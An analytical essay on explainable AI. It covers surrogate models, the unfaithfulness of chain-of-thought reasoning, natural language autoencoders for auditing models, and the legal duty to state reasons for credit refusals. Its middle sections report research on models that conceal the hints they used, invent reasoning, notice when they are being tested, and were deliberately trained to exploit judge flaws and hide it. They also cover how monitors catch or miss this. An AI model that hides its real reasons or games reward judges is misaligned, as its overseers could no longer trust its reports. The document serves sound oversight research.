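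Sullivan and Khalifa argue that a falsehood isn't valuable just because people would have missed a truth without it, as a defender could reply. In their deliberately silly example, people realise that Einstein's IQ has no effect on gases only because they believe that gas particles are a community that has banished Einstein. Their belief leads them to a truth, but few would call it a valuable source of knowledge. Making something easy to notice doesn't make a falsehood valuable either, since prejudice and illusion can do that too.

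Catherine Elgin, by contrast, holds that a model can give understanding if it is "true enough" for its purpose. *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Páez, 2020) builds on this view with two examples. In the first, from Duncan Pritchard, someone believes that vandals burned down their house, but the real cause was faulty wiring, so they don't understand why it burned down. In the second, an engineer uses Newtonian physics to explain why a bridge collapsed. Newton's theory is strictly false, but it would be odd to conclude that the engineer can't understand the collapse.

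Sullivan and Khalifa could accept both verdicts. The errors in Newton's theory are far too small to matter for a bridge, so the engineer's explanation is approximately true about everything relevant. The story about vandals is wrong about the cause. The two sides therefore agree more about which explanations give understanding than about why they do.

The lender's short explanation fits Sullivan and Khalifa's account well. Adding "outside zone Z" removes the error and keeps every truth an applicant could have learned from the explanation, so the falsehood only made the sentence slightly shorter. A large neural network is a harder case, because it may be impossible to write a readable explanation of it without errors. Sullivan and Khalifa distinguish understanding what a model states from understanding the thing it describes, and they accept that people may need an idealization because they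 can't follow anything more accurate. Their argument is therefore a reason to find out which parts of a simplified explanation are true and tell the reader, not a reason to withhold the explanation.

Sullivan and Khalifa claim only that the leading examples fit their account, so it is up to their opponents to find a better example. It would be enough to find a question about what would happen under different conditions that an idealized model could answer and an accurate one couldn't, even with unlimited time for the calculation. Sullivan and Khalifa looked for such a question in a well-known example from quantum physics and found that its author hadn't supplied one.

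### Judging understanding by what people can do

Páez judges an explanation by what it enables people to do. Someone understands a model if they can use it, work out what it would do in other circumstances and find a change that produces the output they want. A surrogate model can provide this understanding if it fits the original model closely enough, comes with clear limits and is easy for its intended users to follow. Páez compares such surrogates to a subway map, which distorts distances and the paths of tunnels but must have the right lines, stations and connections.

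Unlike Fleisher, Páez doesn't think that surrogates are idealizations in Strevens's sense. Several surrogates can imitate a model equally well while relying on different features, so imitating the model well doesn't show that a surrogate has found the features that made the difference. Páez thinks this happens because there is no known truth for the surrogates to match. But the passage he quotes in support is about models fitted to data from the world, whereas a surrogate is fitted to another model, which a tester can run. If one surrogate relies on income and another on postcode, the tester can change each feature and see which affects the model's output. When surrogates differ in this way, that is a reason to test them rather than give up on the truth about the model.

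Páez's main example of a true surrogate is a decision tree by Bastani and colleagues. It imitates a random forest that uses medical records to classify patients as at high or low risk of type II diabetes. In a user study, the tree helped people answer more questions correctly about which groups were at risk than a list of rules did. This shows that people can read the tree, but what they read is true of the forest only where the two agree, and the tree didn't perform as well as the forest.

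Páez's two papers are also hard to reconcile. In the earlier one, Páez objects to explanations that describe only how outputs vary with inputs. He argues that relying on them is like trusting an oracle, because the patterns a model learned from old data may not hold for new data. But the later paper defines a surrogate M of a model f by the condition M(x) ≈ f(x), which also concerns only inputs and outputs, so the objection applies to surrogates too. Páez's standard supports surrogates for people who want to predict a model's decisions and act on them, but it offers less to a hospital that wants to know whether the model will still work when its patients change.

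The standard has the advantage that researchers can test it, but they seldom do. Páez cites a survey of 117 papers on evaluating counterfactual explanations, only 36 of which included user studies.

### Explaining a model's decisions like a person's

Zerilli (2022), in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, asks what people need to know to judge whether a decision was justified. When a council bans tall buildings, it is enough to know that the members wanted to protect a park and believed the ban would do so. People don't need scans of the members' brains. Zerilli argues that a machine that takes over an official's job should meet the same standard, unless there is a special reason to ask for more. Such explanations work because they are short and help people predict what the decision-maker will do. An explanation of a machine's decision with both qualities is therefore often good enough.

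This doesn't require machines to have real beliefs and desires. Zerilli follows the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who pointed out that people can predict a chess computer's moves quite well by treating it as a player that knows the rules and wants to win. Tracing the computer's circuits would give more accurate predictions but take far too long.

A classifier that Ribeiro and colleagues trained to tell wolves from huskies illustrates Zerilli's argument well. LIME showed that the classifier relied on snow in the background, because most wolves in its training pictures stood in snow. In Dennett's terms, it "believes" that snow indicates a wolf. Anyone who knows what a wolf is can see that this is a bad reason, and a description of the network's layers wouldn't change that judgement. Zerilli concludes, against Rudin, that when an explanation misleads people, its imperfect fidelity is not the cause.

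Another of Zerilli's examples shows a weakness in this view. A tool predicts whether prisoners will reoffend from their criminal history and age, both of which are correlated with race in the data. An explanation gives race as the reason for a high score, although race isn't one of the tool's inputs. Zerilli calls this explanation misleading "in some measure" but still valuable, as long as it predicts the scores accurately. But someone checking whether the decision was lawful needs to know whether the tool used race, and the explanation is false on that point.

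Zerilli requires the stated factors to have produced the decision, but he checks this by asking whether they would predict the same outcome if events were replayed. Race could pass that check as long as it stays correlated with history and age. It fails if a tester adds race to the record and changes it while leaving the tool's real inputs alone, because the score stays the same. Zerilli should therefore require explanations to predict well in such altered cases too.

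Florian Boge and Axel Mosig's demand that explanations be testable supports the same conclusion. "The score was high because of race" is testable, and testing shows that it is false. "The tool weighed many relevant factors" is so vague that hardly any result could count against it. An idealized explanation can still be testable. "Outside zone Z, only the margin matters" leaves out how the lender's program works, but a single applicant's case could prove it wrong. Testability doesn't settle how much error is acceptable, but it does ensure that someone can find out how much error there is.

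Zerilli accepts that engineers need deeper explanations to repair a malfunction, and that knowing a system's reasons isn't enough if it relies on a correlation nobody understands. He also limits his argument mainly to systems trained on labelled examples to make predictions and assumes that they have no hidden motives. The argument can't simply be extended to a system that writes its own explanations.

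### From the model to the world

Scientists often want to use a model to understand something else, such as a disease, rather than to understand the model itself. Oh and Jin argue that even a perfectly accurate model and a perfectly faithful explanation aren't enough for that.

They illustrate this with networks that DeGrave and colleagues trained to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. Heat maps showed that the networks relied partly on the markers that label the left and right sides of the image. The researchers confirmed this by swapping the markers between positive and negative images, which changed the output far more than swapping random patches of the same size. The positive and negative images had come from different sources, so features of the source helped to predict the diagnosis. At new hospitals, where this pattern didn't hold, the networks lost about half their performance. The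 heat maps displayed markers and lung damage in the same way, so recognizing that only the lung damage was a sign of disease required knowledge of medicine and of where the images came from.

Testing at new hospitals won't always expose such a problem. Suppose that in every hospital the researchers can reach, sick patients lie in a slightly different position from healthy ones. A network that responds to position and one that responds to lung damage would make the same predictions on every available image. A faithful explanation could show which network uses which feature, but not which feature is part of the disease. To separate the two features, researchers need an image of a sick patient lying in the same position as a healthy one. They could alter an image, or find a ward where everyone lies in the same position. Either way, they must already know something about how position and disease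 affect an X-ray.

A scientist might try to avoid the problem by building known causes into the network's design, so that the network has to follow the same steps as the disease. Oh and Jin reply that the knowledge about the disease then comes from the scientist, not the explanation. The network can also carry out each step in its own way.

They allow that such explanations can still help science by suggesting how a phenomenon might work, provided that existing theory or a possible experiment gives scientists a reason to take the suggestion seriously. Showing how the phenomenon actually works takes further evidence. This seems right, and it applies to every kind of explanation in this debate. A complete account of a network's internal steps is still an account of the network, so the argument gives no reason to prefer it to a surrogate. The argument also doesn't count against Fleisher, who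 defends surrogates as a way to understand models. To refute the argument, someone would have to show that accuracy and faithfulness had justified a claim about nature without outside knowledge.

The diabetes tree shows how easily people can mistake a fact about the model for a fact about the world. Páez suggests that patients could use the tree to decide how to change their lives, because lower cholesterol and less tobacco make the classification more favourable. If the tree matches the forest, the forest would also classify patients who made these changes as being at lower risk. Whether they would actually be less likely to develop diabetes is a medical question, and Páez acknowledges that a surrogate alone doesn't supply the causal knowledge needed to answer it.

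## Are a language model's reports on its own reasoning useful when they are incomplete or wrong?

Zerilli's case for explaining machines as we explain people doesn't cover systems that write their own explanations, as language models do. Before answering a hard question, a current model usually writes a *chain of thought*, a text in which it works towards the answer. This text reads like a record of the model's reasoning. Researchers can also train a second network to describe a model's activations in English. Neither kind of text has to be true to be rewarded in training. A chain of thought is rewarded mainly when the final answer is right, and a description when another network can rebuild the activations from it.

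A language model's reports on its own reasoning may still be useful when they are incomplete or wrong. For example, a model's explanations of its answers can help readers predict its later answers. But a developer who suspects misconduct wants to know what led to an answer the model has already given.

### Planting a cause

To check a model's report, a researcher needs to know a cause of the answer independently of the report. In the *clue test*, the researcher supplies one by asking a question, then asking it again with a hint in the prompt, such as a remark that an expert chose option B. If the model picks B far more often with the hint, the hint must be causing many of those answers. The researcher then counts how often the model's text mentions the hint.

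In an early version from 2023, Turpin and colleagues arranged the examples in a prompt so that the correct option always had the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose that position, and their accuracy on a set of tasks fell by as much as 36%. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, by Barez, Wu and colleagues, reports that the chains of thought never mentioned the ordering and instead argued in detail for the wrong options.

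In 2025, researchers at Anthropic gave models prompts containing a hint that stated an answer. When the models used the hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it only about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Barez and colleagues describe a case in which the hint gave 4 as the answer to a trigonometry problem. The model wrote several lines of invented arithmetic that ended in 4, but an analysis of its internals indicated that those lines had little effect on its answer.

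Explanations that a model writes after answering can leave out even more. Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, gave small open models multiple-choice questions and told them that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. Three models chose this option about 22% of the time without the sentence about the expert, and 64 to 68 percentage points more often with it. When asked why they had chosen the option, three of the four models tested mentioned the expert in fewer than 2% of their explanations, and the fourth in 6.4%. Eftekharizadeh stopped each explanation after 48 tokens, so longer ones might have mentioned the expert more often.

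### What an omission leaves open

These explanations are incomplete, and they will mislead a reader who takes the stated reasons to be the only ones. The omission has two possible causes. The computation that writes the explanation may have no access to the effect of the expert's opinion, and may instead infer a likely reason from the question and the answer. Or it may use information about that effect without stating it. A developer might be able to bring out the missing information with better questions or training in the second case, but not in the first.

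Eftekharizadeh argues that reading an explanation cannot settle whether it used the cue, and that looking inside the network can also mislead. Researchers often offer three kinds of internal evidence that an explanation used the cue. Each could appear even if the explanation did not use it, so each needs its own comparison.

| Evidence | What else could produce it | Comparison needed |
|---|---|---|
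| A few components carry most of the cue's effect on the explanation | Those components matter for any text the model writes | Test other components of the same type in the same layers |
| Copying activations from the answering run shifts the explanation | Any foreign activations would shift it | Copy activations from a run with a different cue |
| A pattern in the activations reveals the cue, and editing the pattern shifts the explanation | Editing any pattern found by the same procedure would shift it | Edit a pattern fitted to scrambled cues |

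In the main experiments, all three kinds of evidence looked promising at some stage but then failed a comparison with a control. Copied activations shifted the explanation by 0.194 on Eftekharizadeh's scale when they came from a run with the same cue and by 0.189 when the cue was different, so the effect barely depended on which cue was used. In the model where editing a pattern had the largest effect, the pattern revealed the cue very accurately, and editing it did more than editing a random pattern of similar shape. But a pattern fitted to scrambled cues reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect, so the comparison with a random pattern was not enough to show that the effect depended on the cue.

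Another model passed on one measure, but the edits being compared differed in size. Switching the cue also changes two things at once, namely which option the expert recommends and whether the expert agrees with the model's answer. Eftekharizadeh therefore concludes only that these experiments don't establish that the models have access to the cue. The experiments don't rule out access either, since the information could take an untested route.

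### Why a chain of thought is not an explanation

Barez and colleagues consider a chain of thought faithful only if its steps are sound, the answer depends on those steps, and the steps include all the relevant causes. For each condition, they collect cases that fail it.

When finding the perimeter of a right-angled triangle with sides of 5, 12 and 13, a model may wrongly calculate the longest side as 16 and then, without comment, use 13 in the final sum to get the correct answer, 30. Following the written steps would give 33, so the model must have obtained the 13 in some way that it didn't write down. In another case, researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The network combined something like a lookup table for sums of roughly that size with other features that calculate. When asked how it had got the answer, the model described the school method of adding the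 digits and carrying the one.

That description gives the right result, just as it does to describe the lender's program as subtraction when it uses a table. But an engineer relying on it to find out why the model gets certain other sums wrong would look for a carrying step that may not exist.

Barez and colleagues think gaps between a model's written reasoning and its computation are hard to avoid. A network does many calculations in parallel, while a text gives one step after another. The network may also reach the same result by several routes, so that deleting a written step doesn't change the answer. For example, a model that has written "144 = 12 × 12" still gives 12 as the square root of 144 after a researcher removes the line. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, present evidence that a model can report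 only a small set of its internal states and that a much larger amount of its processing is automatic. If so, even a model that tried to report everything would leave out most of its processing.

Researchers nevertheless often treat chains of thought as explanations. Barez and colleagues estimate that 244 of 1,000 recent papers that use chains of thought also present them as a way to interpret the model. Among the medical papers, 16 of 42 did. They recommend continuing to use chains of thought for communication but checking them before relying on them, for instance by rewriting or deleting a step to see whether the answer changes. If it does, the step influenced the answer, though the chain may still omit other steps that did.

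Their definition of faithfulness is too strict in one respect. It requires sound steps, so it counts a chain that accurately records a fallacy as unfaithful, even though the quality of reasoning is separate from the accuracy of its description. An auditor would want that record, just as the doctor in the first section needed to see that an image classifier was using the background.

Barez and colleagues also discuss a defence of chains of thought that doesn't require them to be faithful. Suppose a model diagnoses a patient correctly by copying the answer from similar cases in its training data, but justifies the diagnosis with textbook medicine. The justification still helps a doctor to understand and verify the diagnosis. This is a good defence of the text as an argument about the patient, but the text doesn't help the doctor to judge the model, which may fail on the next patient if its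 training data contains no similar case. Barez and colleagues similarly worry that such justifications could hide biases and lead to too much trust when the stakes are high.

### When the model needs the text

*CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), from the AI evaluation organisation METR, defends chains of thought on different grounds, suggesting that the text be treated as a tool rather than an account of the model's reasoning. A model uses it as people use scrap paper, to keep track of work too complicated to do in one go. If so, the text should be most informative when the model can't do the task without it.

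The hints in Anthropic's earlier tests were too simple to show this. A model that reads "the answer is A" has nothing to work out, so it doesn't need to write about the hint. METR confirmed that three of those hints were trivial for every model it tested. METR also found a flaw in using multiple-choice questions, since a model can guess the right option without using the hint.

METR therefore wrote harder questions and harder clues. The questions were mathematics problems with whole-number answers, and METR kept only those that a model got wrong in all ten attempts, so that a correct answer almost certainly came from the clue. The 131 clues ranged from plain statements to puzzles. One was an invented email exchange containing a riddle, followed by an instruction to add 4 to the solution. METR estimated how likely the model was to work out each clue's answer without writing any reasoning.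 It classed clues with a probability of 99% or more as trivial and those with 1% or less as needing a chain of thought.

A chain of thought can be tested for faithfulness in two ways. *Strict faithfulness* requires the model to acknowledge that it used the clue. *Relaxed faithfulness* requires only that the chain show every major step of the reasoning from the clue to the answer, even if the model doesn't admit where the steps came from. Suppose the clue is "7 + 8 × 2". A model that claims to have seen in a dream that it should multiply 8 by 2, and then adds 7, fails the strict test but passes the relaxed one. A model that attributes the number 23 to divine inspiration fails both.

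The models METR tested, which included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen 3 235B, were not reliably faithful in the strict sense, even with complex clues. Under the relaxed standard, however, METR found only three plausible failures among 21,272 cases where the model needed its chain of thought to use the clue. Those three may have been mistakes in METR's labels.

The design explains part of this result. If a model can't decipher a clue without writing, then whenever it deciphers the clue, the work must be somewhere in the text. That work could still have been unreadable, because a model could have tracked its progress with abbreviations or irrelevant-looking sentences. METR found that these models almost always worked in a form that another reader could follow.

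A chain of thought that passes the relaxed test can still contain a lie. In the example, the dream is untrue, although the arithmetic did produce the answer. A reader can learn from such a text how the model reached 23, but it would mislead a reader who wants to know whether the model will admit to using leaked answers.

### Detecting what the model doesn't admit

Someone monitoring a model doesn't have to rely on the model admitting that it used a clue. METR had another language model, OpenAI's o3, read each question, chain of thought and answer, but not the clue, and judge whether the first model had really solved the problem. This detector caught 99.3% of the cases in which the model had used a clue and correctly cleared 96.2% of those in which there was no clue. It still caught about 99% when the clues were trivial, which was when models most often failed to mention them.

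So an unfaithful chain of thought can still reveal that the model used something it left out. If the text makes no progress on a hard problem and then gives the right number, the number must have come from outside the written argument. The detector could succeed by picking up this gap, without identifying the clue or how the model used it. This is useful for deciding which answers to investigate. It would work less well on problems that a model can solve without writing out the steps, because a missing derivation may then have nothing to do with a clue.

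The error rates also have to suit the detector's intended use. Suppose a model cheats in one answer in 1,000. In 100,000 answers, the detector would catch about 99 of the 100 cases of cheating, but it would also flag roughly 3,800 honest answers. Only about one alarm in 40 would be correct, and a small team could not check them all. The false alarm rate also varied with the prompts. It was 0.05% on the set METR used to develop the detector and 3.8% on new prompts.

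METR's results also come from an artificial situation. Without special prompting, the models often ignored the clues, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet ignored many of them more than 85% of the time. METR wrote an unusual prompt that made the models use clues reliably, and it acknowledges that this prompt may also have made them mention clues more often. Using a clue in a mathematics problem is meant to stand in for planning sabotage or pretending to be well behaved. METR expects such plans to be complex enough that a model would benefit from writing them down, which is plausible, but these experiments didn't test it.

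The argument's scope depends on what models can do without writing, which is changing. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into the chain of thought. Lindsey also cites an OpenAI report that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. These models may be able to use a clue without writing out their reasoning even if a 2025 model could not. METR's conclusion about reasoning that needs text could remain true but apply to less and less of what models do.

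### Turning activations into text and back

If more of the reasoning goes unwritten, developers have to look for it in the activations. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a method from Anthropic that puts activations into English. An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input into a code and then rebuilds the input from the code. In a *natural language autoencoder*, the code is ordinary text. It works in four steps:

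1. **Record.** The researcher runs the model on a text and stores the activation h at one word and one layer, usually in the middle or later part of the network.
2. **Describe.** A modified copy of the model, the *verbalizer*, receives h in place of a word and writes a few short passages about it.
3. **Rebuild.** A second copy, cut off after the same layer, reads only those passages and produces its own version of the activation, ĥ. This copy is the *reconstructor*.
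4. **Reward.** In its basic form, the verbalizer's reward is −‖h − ĥ‖², so it does better the closer the rebuilt activation is to the original. The reconstructor learns at the same time to rebuild more accurately.

The measure of success is the share of variance explained:

1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²),

where h̄ is the average activation. If always guessing the average gives a mean squared error of 0.50 and the reconstructions give 0.15, the variance explained is 1 − 0.15/0.50 = 0.7. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' autoencoders for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

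The reward does not require the text to be readable or true. In early experiments, some verbalizers began to produce garbled text while their scores kept rising. The researchers therefore first train both copies on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which is asked to imagine what a language model would be thinking about at a given point in a text, and then penalise the verbalizer for moving too far from the style of these summaries. To check whether the descriptions carried information in a hidden code, they paraphrased them, reordered the passages and translated them into French. Reconstruction became only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to lie in the ordinary meaning of the words.

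### What the descriptions helped to find

The method has already helped explain why early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. In five such conversations, the descriptions referred to the language of the reply long before the model began to use it. One prompt mentioned vodka, but the descriptions referred to Russian before that word appeared, and the model still replied in Russian when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced "vodka" with "champagne". They suspected that the training data contained prompts translated into English but paired with replies in the original language, and they found such examples when they searched it.

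The descriptions didn't have to be accurate in every detail to be useful here. They suggested where to look, and the training data confirmed the suspicion. In another case, a rigged calculator returned 492 for a sum whose answer was 491, and the model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that the model had already worked out the answer and relied on it. A separate method that traces influences through the network supported this account.

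Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also ran a benchmark in which an AI agent had to discover why a model misbehaved. Earlier researchers had built this model from Claude 3.5 Haiku. They first trained it on documents about a fictitious Oxford study, which listed 52 flaws in the automatic judges that score a model's answers during training. For example, the judges gave recipes higher scores if they contained chocolate. The researchers then trained the model to exploit 47 of these flaws and conceal that it was doing so. To succeed, the agent had to discover that the model knew it was exploiting flaws in its judges.

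Agents with the autoencoder managed this without any access to the training data, which agents with earlier tools could not reliably do. The autoencoder also helped agents that could search all of the training data. It did not help agents that could search only the part containing the fictitious study, because they found the study almost immediately. It also did not significantly increase the number of individual bad habits that agents discovered. It mainly helped agents connect a habit, such as adding chocolate, with the idea that judges reward it.

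Two features of the benchmark affect what this success shows. The researchers changed the grading rules to credit evidence from inside the model, which they thought the older rules undervalued, and this probably favours tools that supply such evidence. The verbalizer was also a copy of the misbehaving model, so it could have named the Oxford study from its own memory, with the activation serving only as a prompt. That may not matter to an auditor, since the model's weights contain the incriminating knowledge either way, but it would mean the text described what the model had learned in general, not what was happening at that point in the conversation.

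### Invented details

The verbalizer's descriptions frequently contain false statements. For a passage about Korean historical records, it mentioned a particular chronicle that the passage didn't name. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about the general theme were true more often than claims about names or quotations, and that claims were more reliable when they recurred at several neighbouring words. Reconstruction improved during training, but the rate of false claims stayed about the same. The researchers therefore recommend reading the descriptions for themes and treating them as hypotheses to test by other means.

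A reader can check a claim about the input against the input itself, but has no transcript of the model's thoughts to check a claim that the model is "trying to mislead the grader". The invented details that people can catch are therefore weak evidence of how often the verbalizer invents thoughts.

### Finding a state and describing it

Šekrst and Geld (2026) raise a deeper objection to the reward itself in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*. They argue that successful reconstruction shows that a text identifies an activation, not that it describes the activation truly. They compare the text to a witness's description, which can let the police pick a suspect out of a line-up without establishing what the suspect did.

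Their argument runs as follows:

1. A description can contain an identifying part and a characterizing part. For example, "this state responds to words like 'sorry'" tells the reconstructor which state to rebuild, while "the model is deciding to soften bad news" tells a reader what the state does.
2. If the identifying part is enough to rebuild the activation, removing the other part costs nothing.
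3. If the characterizing part does affect the result, it earns credit for moving the rebuilt activation closer to the original, whether or not it is true.
4. A false account that moves the activation to the same place would therefore score as well as a true one.
5. So a good reconstruction score doesn't support what the description claims about the state's role.

One result from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues seems to support the opposite conclusion. Deleting a single true claim from a description worsened reconstruction more than deleting a false one. Šekrst and Geld reply that all of these claims were about the input text, so they belonged to the identifying part. False claims related to the text also helped more than unrelated ones, as one would expect if the score rewards closeness and true claims are usually the closest.

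An experiment by another group of researchers supports the objection. They trained autoencoders for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, starting one on honest summaries and another on deliberately false ones written by Claude. After full training, the autoencoder that started on false summaries explained 68% of the variance, almost as much as the other's 70%. But only 0.7% of its claims about the input were true, compared with 7.6% for the other. Training for reconstruction had reduced the latter figure from 21%. The training did remove irrelevant material, however. When every initial summary ended with a demand for the destruction of Carthage, the demand disappeared early in training.

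These percentages come from a small model, and the autoencoder for Claude Opus 4.6 produces true claims much more often. The false summaries usually quoted the last word of the input correctly, and that word contributes a lot to the reconstruction. This fits Šekrst and Geld's account well, because a few correct words can identify the state even when the rest of the description is invented.

### Editing the description

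Intervention gives a better test, as it did when replacing Texas with California changed the model's answer from Austin to Sacramento. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 to continue a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". The description of the model's activation at the line break suggested it was planning to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", then had the reconstructor turn both versions into activations. They added the scaled difference between the two to the model's real activation. The model then often ended the couplet with "mouse" or "house", though the method worked only about half the time and produced some odd lines.

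The edit might have made the word "mouse" more likely regardless of what the model was planning. A further experiment addresses this possibility. The researchers asked the model for an odd number but also gave it code that rewarded even ones, and it almost always gave an even number. They then edited the descriptions so that even numbers brought a penalty. The model gave odd numbers more often than it did before the edit or after a random change to its activations.

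Šekrst and Geld accept that these edits matter, but point out that the intervention, not the reconstruction score, tested the description. They also question whether the result reveals a belief about rewards. The edit may act like an extra line in the prompt stating that even numbers bring a penalty, and the altered state could represent the instructions or be a disposition to give certain answers. This distinction may not matter to an engineer who wants to know what would change the model's answer, but it matters more to someone who reads the description as evidence of what the model wanted.

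Eftekharizadeh's results suggest a more practical worry, because the researchers compared their edit with a random change, and that kind of comparison would have missed the problem with the scrambled cues. A stricter comparison would edit the same description in an irrelevant way and pass it through the same reconstructor. If replacing "reward" with an unrelated word produced just as many odd numbers, the word "penalty" would not explain the effect. This is a real possibility because small changes to the prompt could alter the model's preference for even numbers.

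### When nobody can check the answer

Developers most want these tools when they don't know the truth. One such case is whether a model recognizes that it is being tested, since it may then behave better than it would in ordinary use. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined descriptions for 50 words in each of Claude Opus 4.6's responses and counted a response as aware if any description indicated a test. They found awareness in more than 5% of responses on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those 10 the model never mentioned a test in writing. Measured awareness rose when they steered the model towards awareness and fell when they steered it away. It also tended to fall when they made the prompts more realistic.

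Šekrst and Geld object that these results show only that some internal state differs between tests and ordinary use. That state could represent an artificial style or the format of a known exam, and the verbalizer might add the idea of being tested. They conclude that the advice to verify hypotheses by other means fails for hidden aims and unspoken beliefs, where people need the tool most, because there is nothing to verify the hypotheses against.

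That conclusion is too strong, because their own proposals include a way to test descriptions. They want descriptions to separate what identifies a state from what characterizes it, to have a known error rate, and to be tested by intervention before anyone relies on them in an audit. Researchers can intervene without knowing the model's true beliefs. If a description suggests that a model is behaving well because it suspects a test, a researcher can edit out the state described as suspicion and see whether the model's behaviour gets worse. The result may not settle whether the model has a belief, but it would show whether the state has the worrying effect. The test would still need good comparisons, and a failed edit could mean only that the researcher had chosen the wrong layer.

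Lindsey reports that Anthropic now runs production monitors based on methods for translating activations into text, but that its interpretability team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Investigators can check a false alarm against the conversation or the training data, but a problem that a monitor misses is harder to notice. In a test that gave Claude Opus 4.6 an opportunity for blackmail, the autoencoder detected awareness of the test less often than the model stated it in writing, apparently because few of the 50 sampled words came from the passages containing those statements. The autoencoder's descriptions of words right next to the statements didn't mention a test either.

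## What must an explanation get right for the person a decision affects?

People who are refused a loan usually can't run the lender's model or examine its activations. They get a letter, and they may want to learn from it why the lender refused them, whether they have grounds to challenge the decision, and what they could change to get a loan.

The applicant in zone Z from the earlier example has an income of 55, a debt of 30 and a margin of 25. The lender writes, "Your debt is too high for your income." This works as advice, because paying off 5 would bring approval. It is incomplete as a reason, because the same finances would be enough at any address outside the zone. It is almost useless for challenging the decision, because it gives the applicant no cause to suspect that their postcode counted, and the postcode rule is what they would be most likely to dispute.

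*Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!* (Freiesleben and König, 2023) describes the same conflict with age. A counterfactual meant as advice should leave age out, because nobody can become younger. Age discrimination may be a good ground for a complaint, though, so a counterfactual meant to support one can include age. A letter written to give advice can therefore leave out what a challenger needs even if every sentence in it is true. *How should an explanation be?* (Bringas Colmenarejo, State and Comandé, 2025) points out that a developer who is debugging the model needs something different again.

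### The duty to give reasons in the United States

Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, an American lender that turns someone down must give specific reasons, and Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires the principal ones. In its official commentary on the regulation, *Comment for 1002.9*, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau states that the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A lender with a scoring system may name only factors in that system. It may not leave out a principal reason, even one with no obvious connection to repayment, such as the age of the applicant's car.

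The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. For example, it can cite "length of residence" without adding that the period was too short. The commentary doesn't require a specific number of reasons but advises that more than four are unlikely to help.

This mainly requires the truth about behaviour, namely which factors led to the refusal. It also makes one modest requirement about mechanism, that any factor the explanation names must have entered the score. In Zerilli's example, the reoffending tool never receives race as an input, so an explanation that named race would fail this requirement, however well it predicted the tool's scores.

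The CFPB applied these duties to algorithms in two circulars. In the first, from 2022, it confirmed that lenders must give accurate reasons however complex their algorithms are. In the second, from 2023, it warned that a lender may not rely on the unmodified checklist of common reasons for refusal in the CFPB's sample forms if the real reason isn't there, as quoted by Compliance Alliance. The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. They were among 67 documents withdrawn that day, and the SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* notes that the withdrawal is not necessarily final. The duties remain because, as Shanklin and colleagues explain, they come from the Act, the regulation and the commentary.

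The applicant's chance of contesting a postcode rule did change in 2026. For decades, Regulation B recognized an "effects test", under which a lending practice could be unlawful because it harmed a protected group without adequate justification, even if the lender meant no harm. In April 2026 the CFPB issued a rule abolishing the test, a change that Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB’s Final Rule* (2026) describes as a rollback of fair lending enforcement. The rule took effect on 21 July. Fair-housing groups and others have sued, but according to Consumer Finance Monitor they didn't ask the court to suspend the rule, and the two sides will be filing arguments until January 2027.

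For now, someone who discovers the rule for zone Z and wants to challenge it under Regulation B must show that the lender intended to discriminate, though they may be able to bring a claim under other laws. PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) reports a Federal Reserve warning that rent and employment records can act as proxies for unfair lending, and a postcode can do the same.

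The change makes honest reasons more important. As Shanklin and colleagues recount, Congress wanted notices of refusal partly because lenders that must explain themselves are less likely to discriminate. The notices have this effect only if a lender can't conceal a forbidden reason by giving an innocent one.

Some states go further than federal law. *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026) reports that from 1 January 2027, banks in Colorado will have to disclose when they use AI in decisions that affect customers, show people all the data the AI used to refuse them a loan or account, and let them correct errors. In zone Z, the data would presumably include the postcode, so the applicant could at least ask about it, but the list wouldn't show that the postcode had changed the decision.

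### What European law requires

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. Legal scholars disagreed for years about whether this amounts to a right to an explanation. Wachter, who helped introduce counterfactual explanations, argued that it doesn't.

A mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. In February 2025, the EU Court of Justice held in case C-203/22 that she could demand a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Telling her to what extent different personal data would have changed the result could be enough, but a complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not. If a firm objects that an explanation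 would reveal trade secrets, it must give the disputed information to the authority or court, which then weighs the competing interests.

The court rejected the fullest account of the mechanism and accepted something close to a counterfactual, which describes behaviour, even though the phrase "procedure and principles actually applied" sounds like a demand for truth about mechanism. The word "actually" still rules out an invented procedure. The court also treated the explanation as a means of contesting the decision. That seems to count against a lender that mentions the change in debt but not the change in postcode, although the judgment doesn't discuss such a case.

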